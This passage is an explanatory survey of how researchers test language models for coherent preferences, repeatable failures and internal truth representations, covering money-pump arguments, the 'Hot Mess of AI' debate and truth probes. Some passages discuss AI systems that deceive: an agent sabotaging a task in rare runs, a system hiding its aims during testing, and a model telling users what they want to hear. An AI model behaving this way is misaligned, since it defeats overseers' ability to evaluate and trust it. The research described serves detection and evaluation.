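Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM's. Tak and colleagues tested the axioms more directly and found that models with reasoning followed them more consistently.

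A curve that falls once, from 90% to 85%, fails the ladder test even though the majority choice never changes. But a model that always answers "A" gets a perfect score, because it chooses the ladder's outcome exactly half the time at every step. The average curve of Claude Opus 4.6 was notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, compared with 77.2% across all configurations. Its top score may partly come from choices that did not respond to the improvements. Still, a formula based on a ladder's steps predicted held-out choices well, so the models were not choosing at random.

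Models' moral choices are also only partly consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short scenarios that differed in severity and in the order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices. Only eight sets followed a ranking decisively, with every preference at 90% or more. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a ranking.

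### Scoring choices without correct answers

Another way to test preferences, proposed by Andrews, is to give a model a budget and a list of prices, ask what it would buy, and repeat this with different prices. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that some utility function on which more is better can explain the purchases if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. The answers can therefore be tested without anyone deciding what the model ought to buy.

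Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two loaves. Each day, it could have bought the other day's basket for $8. It therefore revealed a preference for Monday's basket over Tuesday's on Monday, and the opposite preference on Tuesday. The axiom forbids this kind of contradiction, including when it arises through a longer chain of purchases.

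The critical cost efficiency index measures how bad the violation is. The tester counts an alternative basket as affordable only if it costs less than some fraction of the budget, and lowers that fraction until the contradictions disappear. In the example they disappear at 80%, so the index is 0.8. A model with no violations scores 1, and Andrews suggests using the shortfall from 1 as a penalty in evaluation or training. The index can miss a violation when a basket costs exactly the budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this with probability one.

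A model that spends every budget entirely on apples also scores 1, because it maximises the number of apples it buys. Andrews accepts that coherence does not determine which goal a model has.

The evidence so far is limited. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But those problems involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Andrews also cites work in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases substantially less consistent.

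A richer test would check whether one set of credences and one utility function together explain a model's choices among bets. Echenique and Saito published such a test in 2015, but Andrews found no published application of it to language models. Some models would probably fail it, since Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3, with reasoning, strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a pattern the test does not allow. Andrews notes that such caution may be desirable and that weaker tests permit it.

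### Does a capable agent need coherent preferences?

If incoherent preferences always led to losses, developers might expect capable systems to become coherent without any special effort. The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable agent does not accept a sure loss that it could have avoided.
2. If an agent's preferences violate completeness, transitivity or independence, some series of offers will lead it to such a loss.
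3. A capable agent's preferences therefore satisfy these three axioms.
4. If they also satisfy continuity, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

The example of the diner's vouchers supports the second premise for transitivity. For independence, suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. It starts with the toss between A and C and pays 10 cents to swap it for the toss between B and C. If the coin gives it B, it pays another 10 cents to swap B for A. It ends with A or C, as it would have without trading, but has 10 or 20 cents less.

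Incomplete preferences seem to allow a similar trap. Suppose an agent prefers a week in Rome with $50 in spending money to the same week without it, but has no preference between either of these and a week in the Alps. It swaps Rome with $50 for the Alps, since it doesn't consider the Alps worse, and then swaps the Alps for Rome without the money, which leaves it with the same week in Rome and $50 less.

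The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales both reject the argument from exploitability. Thornley objects that the agent can escape this trap while its preferences remain incomplete, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up Rome with $50, it refuses Rome without the money and goes to the Alps. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can always keep what it has, this rule guarantees that it never ends up with something worse than an option it gave up. The second premise is then false for completeness.

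Defenders of the argument can reply that remembering refusals makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Two agents holding the same ticket to the Alps would respond differently to the same offer because they had refused different things. On one view, a rational choice depends only on what is still available. But that view is a further claim about rationality, and an agent that remembers its refusals loses no money by violating it.

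A stronger reply is that incomplete preferences make an agent miss gains. Suppose an agent values culture and exercise, has no rate of exchange between them, and accepts a swap only if it loses neither. It will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One adds three units of culture and removes one unit of exercise, and the other adds three units of exercise and removes one of culture. The agent would refuse either offer and gain nothing, but if it commits in advance to accept whichever comes, it gains one unit of each on average. An agent that makes enough commitments like this will behave as if it had a fixed rate of exchange. An agent that can plan and commit therefore has a reason to fill some gaps in its preferences, but the argument doesn't show that every capable agent will fill all of them.

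The first premise is also doubtful as a prediction about current language models. GPT-5.4 is highly capable by ordinary standards but often contradicted itself in the ladder test. Developers may have had little reason to remove such contradictions if nobody was exploiting them. Thornley's rule would be hard for a model to follow across separate conversations, because the model would need a record of what it had refused.

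### When the setting changes

An agent's preferences can be consistent on each occasion but differ between occasions. In Tak and colleagues' gambling experiment, Qwen3 with reasoning on closely followed expected value under neutral conditions, but almost never gambled when the prompt told it to feel fear. A trader could in principle exploit this difference. The neutral model should pay $6 for a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, and the fearful model should sell it back for $5. The trader would gain $1 even if each set of choices were internally consistent.

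Whether this counts as incoherence depends on whether the instruction to feel fear should affect the model's choices. A developer might want a model to play a fearful character convincingly. Under Andrews's rule for credences, which also applies to choices, only contradictions within one role would count. Someone always has to decide which changes of circumstance matter, because any set of choices can look consistent if every change creates a new option. Even the diner with the vouchers has transitive preferences if "pasta after soup" and "pasta at the start" count as different dishes.

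A larger change is to test whether models do better work for the outcomes they choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, promising that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared work done for outcomes the model had ranked high and low. Excluding ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

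The models did better work when asked directly for effort, producing the winning text 76.8% of the time. Promising to fund something harmful made their work worse. A conscientious translator might also do her best whichever charity receives the fee, so the result doesn't show that the stated preferences were meaningless. But it counts against assuming that a ranking from forced choices describes goals a model pursues elsewhere.

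When a developer uses a model's preferences in place of a person's, even small changes in the question can affect the results. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies that depended on the form of the question and on the model. It recommends testing whether a model is consistent on the relevant items before relying on its answers, and checking those answers against people's judgments where possible.

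## The same result on repeated attempts

A model's most common answers to a set of questions can be free of contradictions, and its preferences free of cycles, yet it can still give a different answer the next time a tester asks one of the questions. This matters to anyone who will run the model only once, such as a programmer who leaves it to repair a bug overnight.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that keeps failing makes the same mistake each time or fails in different ways. Their interest was in safety. An AI system that competently pursued a goal its developers never intended would presumably fail consistently, whereas a "hot mess" would fail unpredictably, in ways more like industrial accidents.

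### Dividing up the error

Statisticians split average squared error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the average output and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average. A kitchen scale that always reads 70 grams light has bias but no variance. One whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight has variance but no bias. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

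error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q), with both sums running over all questions q

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that all its error comes from variation.

Statisticians usually do this calculation by training a model many times and measuring how much its predictions vary. Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question repeatedly. The variation comes from the random choice of tokens and, in some experiments, from changing the example questions in the prompt. A model that reliably gave one answer after one set of examples and another after a different set would therefore count as variable, even if its behaviour was not random.

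Suppose a model has to write code that passes a single test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the target is 1. If the model passes with probability p, its average outcome is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to the error, 1 − p. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the model's success rate.

| Successful attempts | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
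|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The models in the first and last rows have the same variance, but the one with much less error scores as far less coherent because variance makes up most of its error. A model that fails every time gets 0, while one that never fails has no score because its variance and error are both zero.

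### Several answers, several questions and stated probabilities

This arithmetic covers a simplified case with one question, two outcomes and squared error. With more than two possible answers, the score also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly a quarter of the time. Error-incoherence is 0.25 for the first model if it always picks the same wrong option when it fails, and 0.50 for the second if it spreads its failures evenly over the three wrong options.

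Pooling over questions also weakens the score's link with the success rate, because the questions with the largest errors count most. Suppose a model gets nine questions right 9 times in 10 and always fails a tenth question. Its total variance is 0.81 and its total error is 1.9, so its score, the ratio of the two, is 0.43. If it improves until it always gets the nine questions right, the score drops to 0, because the only remaining error is on the tenth question, which it still always fails. So a model that improves can score as more or less coherent, depending on which errors it stops making.

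For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms. They asked the leading commercial models to state a probability for each option, which let the models express uncertainty. The error of an attempt is −log f(correct), where f(c) is the probability the model gave to option c. The average prediction, f̄, is a geometric mean of the attempts, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The two parts of the error are then:

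bias term = −log f̄(correct)

variance term = average over attempts of Σ f̄(c) × log( f̄(c) / f(c) ), with the sum running over the options c

The variance term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a question has two options and a model assigns the correct one a probability of 90% in one attempt and 50% in the next. The average prediction is 75%, the error is 0.40, and the variance term is 0.11, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.28. If the model had assigned 75% both times, the variance would be zero and all the error would count as bias, even if 75% honestly reflected the model's uncertainty.

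When a model answers with a bare letter, the KL version still gives the worse model the better score. Each attempt counts as a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the rest. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add a trillionth to each probability. With two options, a model right once in ten attempts gets 0.11, and a model right nine times in ten gets almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues report that squared error and the KL version produced similar patterns in their experiments.

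### Longer reasoning

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included GPQA (a set of very hard science questions), 5,700 questions from MMLU, and the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. Other questions were about AI safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, this meant three attempts with each of ten sets of example questions. A check with 100 attempts suggested that 30 are enough for a stable average over all the questions, but not for a reliable figure on any single question.

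Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, then calculated each group's error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, on the programming problems, with the number of actions the model took. Some safety questions had no answer options, and so no fixed target for calculating bias. For these, the researchers converted the answers into vectors and measured only the variation among them, which also generally increased with longer reasoning. In one of the most variable multiple-choice cases, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt, switching between two options about being disconnected.

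Making more mistakes needn't raise the share that comes from variance, because a model could make the same mistake every time. So the result isn't obvious, as one reader objected, just because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. In the example with a single test, a harder problem would lower the score. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, so the link between score and success rate in that example can't explain the result.

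Difficulty could still matter in other ways, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both. They found the same pattern in the programming problems when they split the attempts by number of actions.

A second critic accepts this correlation but doubts that it shows anything about the models. On many questions, short arguments may lead to only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more in their answers, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because short and long arguments could differ in this way within a single question.

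Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that length itself causes the incoherence. Some models let users set a reasoning budget, and a larger budget makes them reason for longer. Raising it improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered the error-incoherence of every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models notice and correct mistakes, but the companies don't publish how their budgets work. When a model reasons for longer without a larger budget, it may already be confused. Length would then be a useful warning sign, but cutting the attempt short would not necessarily help.

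A third critic argues that the score combines at least three kinds of failure. A model may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, may never look up information that was one step away, or may have all the relevant information and still make a bad choice because its values are poorly calibrated for the situation. The critic expects the first kind to explain most of the rise with length. To test this, the critic proposes repeating the instruction just before the model acts and, if the failure persists, giving the model an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that remained after both changes would belong to the last kind.

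The critic reports no results from this test. The proposal is useful because the failures need different repairs, but some may not appear as variance in the score. A model that never checks whether a file is in use before deleting it will make the same mistake every time, which counts as bias.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size.

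Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper emphasised that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, calls this emphasis selective and argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. In one of the exceptions, Google's Gemma 3 family on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. A co-author replied that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison, with mixed results in the third.

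Neither of those two settings involves repeated attempts at the same task. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. But the transformers ran at temperature zero, so repeating a run would have produced the same result, and the variance came from using 4,096 different starting points. RobertM also objects that the smaller transformers were biased because they lacked ability, which makes them poor evidence about systems that have the ability but pursue the wrong goal.

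The other setting was a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities included AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The instructions described coherence partly as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, so a large company with many aims could get a low rank even if it handled the same order in the same way every time.

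The evidence that error-incoherence rises with size in language models comes mainly from the hardest questions, where the trend is noisy. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging is the most direct way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias stayed the same, so the error-incoherence fell too.

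Averaging helps more when the bias is small. For a model that succeeds 9 times in 10, averaging 32 attempts reduces the variance from 0.09 to about 0.003, and the squared error from 0.10 to about 0.013. For a model that succeeds once in 10, the squared error falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

Taking a majority vote affects the score differently. If nine attempts vote on a question with two possible answers, and each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. The vote is much more accurate and repeatable than a single attempt. But it produces a single answer instead of an average, so its error-incoherence again equals its success rate and rises from 0.90 to 0.999. Combining attempts can therefore make a system appear more or less coherent, depending on how the tester scores the combined answer.

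Neither method works well for an agent that acts in the world. Someone can ask a model the same science question 32 times and average the answers, but an agent can't send 32 versions of an email and average them. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions are often irreversible and that small variations can accumulate over a long series of actions.

### The dispute over the name

The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence". RobertM mainly objects that the paper defined the word narrowly but drew conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. RobertM asks why anyone should consider such a model less dangerous.

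One author agreed about the broken model. On the second point, the author argued that if a model's failures vary, any unintended goal it pursues is less likely to stay the same over time or across copies of the model, which would be better. This is a reasonable point about the failures the researchers sampled, but the score can't establish that the failures are aimless. An agent that sabotages its task in one run out of 100 and otherwise does it perfectly has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whether the sabotage is a random slip or a deliberate response to some rare feature of the prompt.

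In a comment on RobertM's post, an author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one attempt are related. An agent could pick a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it steadily to the end. Its failures would vary greatly between runs, but each run would look coherent on its own.

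*The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post were then revised. The conference abstract uses the term "error incoherence", and the current paper uses "error-incoherence". The change in terminology is incomplete, since the current abstract still describes larger models as "more incoherent" in several settings. The revised blog post presents the results as one piece of evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

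The strength of that evidence is still disputed. A commenter who partly defended the paper argued that if AI systems become good at pursuing goals before they acquire the right ones, their failures should be consistent, because a capable system has no reason to choose at random between a good plan and a bad one. Frequent inconsistent failures would then be evidence against this scenario, though the commenter thought the existing evidence was extremely weak. RobertM replied that a system hiding its aims could look friendly but incoherent during testing.

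The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Systems that reliably optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that evolve step by step, as a language model does when it generates text. RobertM objects that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training produces those anyway. An author of the paper accepted this and said that developers have to work for almost every useful property. The argument therefore suggests that consistent behaviour won't appear without effort, but not that it is harder to achieve than grammar.

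Hägele and colleagues limit the conclusion because part of a model's bias can come from the training objective, if developers reward something other than what they want. More capable models may follow that objective more closely and with less variation, in which case most of the remaining error would be bias. The researchers believe their tasks had no serious mismatch of this kind, so their results don't show how often it occurs elsewhere. They conclude that research on badly specified rewards becomes relatively more important.

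### Repeatability as a target

Variation can be harmless or even useful. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern. The commenter would also find a model useless for creative writing if it produced the same text every time. A developer who wants repeatable results has to decide which parts should repeat. For example, two repairs to a program may look different but both pass all the tests.

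Even where repetition is desirable, error-incoherence would be a poor quantity to minimise. A model that succeeds in half its attempts could lower its score from 0.50 to 0 by failing every time. Adding a measure of accuracy would prevent consistent failure from counting as an improvement, but the two measures would sometimes conflict. A model that improves from 5 to 9 successes in 10 attempts at the same problem raises its error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.90.

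Developers can avoid this conflict by measuring how often a model succeeds several times in a row. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 9 times in 10 has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, while a model that succeeds once in 10 has a one in ten billion chance.

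## What probes for truth measure

All the measures so far score a model's outputs, which can be incoherent even if the model represents the facts coherently inside. If testers could read a model's beliefs from its activations, they could apply the same tests to those readings. This would be especially useful for a model that had learned to tell users what they want to hear, provided that the readings captured belief and not just something correlated with it.

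### Training a truth probe

A truth probe is a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) start with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at the last token, which can carry information from the whole statement. They record these separately for each layer, or successive stage of the network's computation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model they mainly study, has 32 layers, and each gives 4,096 numbers per statement.

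They then subtract the average activations and fit a weight for each number:

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h))

Here h is the list of activations after the subtraction, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of their products. With only two activations, weighted 2 and −1, a statement with activations of 1 and 0.5 would get a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. If the first activation were −1 instead, the sum would be −2.5 and the probability 8%. The weights form an arrow, called the truth direction, in the space of possible activations. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement.

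Poulis and colleagues keep 30% of the statements for testing. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

A probe trained this way needs labels, so researchers can train it only on questions whose answers they already know. It will also use anything in the activations that correlates with the labels, whether or not that is truth.

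### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace the labels with coherence. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

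loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes it when neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0.

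The loss is also 0 when the probabilities are 0 and 1, so the probe can separate questions into two groups without determining which group has "yes" as its answer. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever assignment of answers to groups was more accurate, though they also described a way to choose the assignment without labelled data.

The tests of CCS used models that are now old. Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS also looked promising for models that say false things. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

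Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can satisfy the consistency conditions perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had reasoned that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could classify every question with an even number of letters as "Yes" and the rest as "No". For "Are cows birds?", which has 12 letters, it would assign "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0. These add up to 1 and express complete confidence, so the loss is zero.

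The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple weighting of activations could implement it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether CCS would detect an irrelevant feature. They asked the model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They then trained CCS probes from 50 different starting points. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

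Two standard methods for finding the most prominent pattern in data also found the planted words, although neither has a consistency condition. CCS may therefore have worked in the original experiments because truth was often prominent in the activations, rather than because it is consistent.

Adding more conditions would exclude the letter-counting probe. For example, it would soon fail if it had to classify "A and B" as true exactly when it classified both A and B as true. But a probe that tracked a well-informed person's beliefs could pass every such test if those beliefs were coherent. This is the old objection about rival coherent systems, and it means coherence alone can't identify what a model believes.

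### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose testing a candidate for belief against four standards, the same four that came up earlier for internal representations in general:

- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A tester can check this on settled facts, such as which country Paris is in.
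- Coherence: the readings should obey logic or probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". A tester can check this without knowing the facts, because the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd.
- Uniformity: one way of reading beliefs should work across subjects. A tester can train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants.
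- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. A tester can change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat these as matters of degree, and think that none is enough alone. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included negated statements. Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other confusions are harder to remove. For example, testers have to use settled facts, and the true statements about these are nearly always the ones that are easy to verify online, so a probe could be detecting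 either property.

Use is the hardest standard to test, because nobody knows in detail how a language model arrives at its output. Accurate beliefs help both someone who wants to inform and someone who wants to deceive, so a tester can't always predict how a change in belief should affect the output. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use a probe trained on cities to find out what the model believed about medicine.

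### Does the truth direction stay the same?

Negation remains a good test of both coherence and uniformity. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. For example, it scored the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" higher than the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

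These readings probably occur because the early layers associate Paris with France but have not yet combined this with the word "not". That is more likely than the model holding contradictory beliefs. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and one that marks truth with or without negation explained about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the second explained more in the middle layers, where the probe trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

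*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggests that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe. It compared affirmative and negated statements on six topics in increasingly capable Llama models. Poulis and colleagues report that its probes transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to general-knowledge questions.

Part of the difficulty may be the number of steps needed to evaluate a statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require only the same simple facts and counting. A probe trained on lists of five cities reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new lists of five, but one trained on lists of two reached only 0.57. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The model might still represent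 truth in these cases in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, so a failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Instructions also affect the truth directions that probes find. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. In some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse on activations recorded with it. But the instruction also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on geography. Adding instructions raised the average AUROC on simple facts to 0.96 for a probe trained on sums with two operations, which had transferred only weakly before.

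Other kinds of context can justifiably change a probe's output. According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that a premise placed before a statement can change the output. It should change if the premise is evidence about the statement. A tester can look for unwarranted changes by comparing the effects of relevant context and meaningless text, as *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) does with random characters and words.

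The position of a lie in a conversation also affects how well a probe detects it. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to think about truth and lies improved the results a lot. This suggests that the information was still available, but not at the position where the probe was applied.

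The broadest comparison is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which covers definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. It also tests flattering lies and existing honesty benchmarks. A probe trained on one domain often failed on another, but a probe trained on all of them together performed well. Because the joint probe could have been adding up several specialised directions, the paper also selectively removed directions from the activations. It found some directions that all the domains shared, some that only a few shared, and some that were specific to one.

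Probes transferred better to a new domain when their directions were more similar to that of a probe trained on that domain. This similarity, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Steering the models along specialised directions was also more effective than steering them along general ones. The direction that best satisfies uniformity therefore differs from the one that best satisfies use, so a developer may need one direction for monitoring a model and another for changing it.

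### Contradictions in stories

A story can contradict itself without containing any false statement about the world. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on human readers. In both versions of one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger, but only one version has introduced her as a vegetarian. The sentence in which she orders is identical in both, so a probe that reads the activations at the end of that sentence can't distinguish the versions from its words alone.

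The researchers trained probes at this point and at the end of the story, and kept both versions of each story in the same set, either training or test. They also asked each model to rate the stories' coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the end | Rating, coherent version | Rating, contradictory version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
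| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2% | 62.5% | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0% | 60.0% | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 |

The gaps here are the differences between the two average ratings. The paper reports slightly different gaps, such as 1.66 for Llama 3.1 70B, which don't match its averages. Either way, three of the six models hardly lowered their ratings for the contradictory stories, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B lowered theirs by more than a point.

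The contrast between probes and ratings is partly due to how they were tested. The researchers applied the probe where the problem was and trained it on labelled stories, whereas a model rating a story had to find the problem itself. The probe at the end of the story is a fairer comparison, and it was right only 60% to 82% of the time. The models' own responses about coherence distinguished the two versions with 52% to 77% accuracy, and for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B they were more accurate than the probe at the end.

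The probe may also have detected surprise. All six models found the crucial sentence less probable in the contradictory version, but a good story can contain surprises without contradicting itself. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their stories can't separate surprise from contradiction. The probes and the models' predictions both responded more strongly to events that clashed with a setting, such as old jeans in a formal restaurant, than to people who acted out of character. Human reading times showed no significant difference between these two kinds of contradiction. The models may have relied more on what usually happens in restaurants than on the story's earlier description of Mary.

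*When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models can mistake familiarity for coherence. The study tested ten models on short Dutch texts. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The text is incoherent because she hasn't eaten an apple before. But people tend to read such a text more easily if it has already mentioned an apple, an effect psychologists call a coherence illusion.

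The models showed the same pattern. Takmaz and colleagues measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word "apple". Surprisal was lowest when Megan had eaten an apple. When she had eaten a pear, it was lower if the text said she had not eaten an apple than if it didn't mention apples, so a mention raised the word's probability even in a denial.

The researchers also trained a probe on a small Dutch model to tell apart the four combinations of fruit eaten and fruit not eaten. It was right 71.88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This figure may be optimistic because it is the best result on the test texts during training. The probe could also have succeeded by tracking where the critical word had appeared, without representing whether the story made sense. Most of its errors confused coherent texts with illusions.

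Takmaz and colleagues then switched off the 25 attention heads whose behaviour differed most between the illusions and the plainly incoherent texts. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Surprisal stayed the same for texts that never mentioned the critical fruit beforehand, but changed for all the others. The heads apparently help the model connect "again" with earlier events, including events that the text says did not happen.

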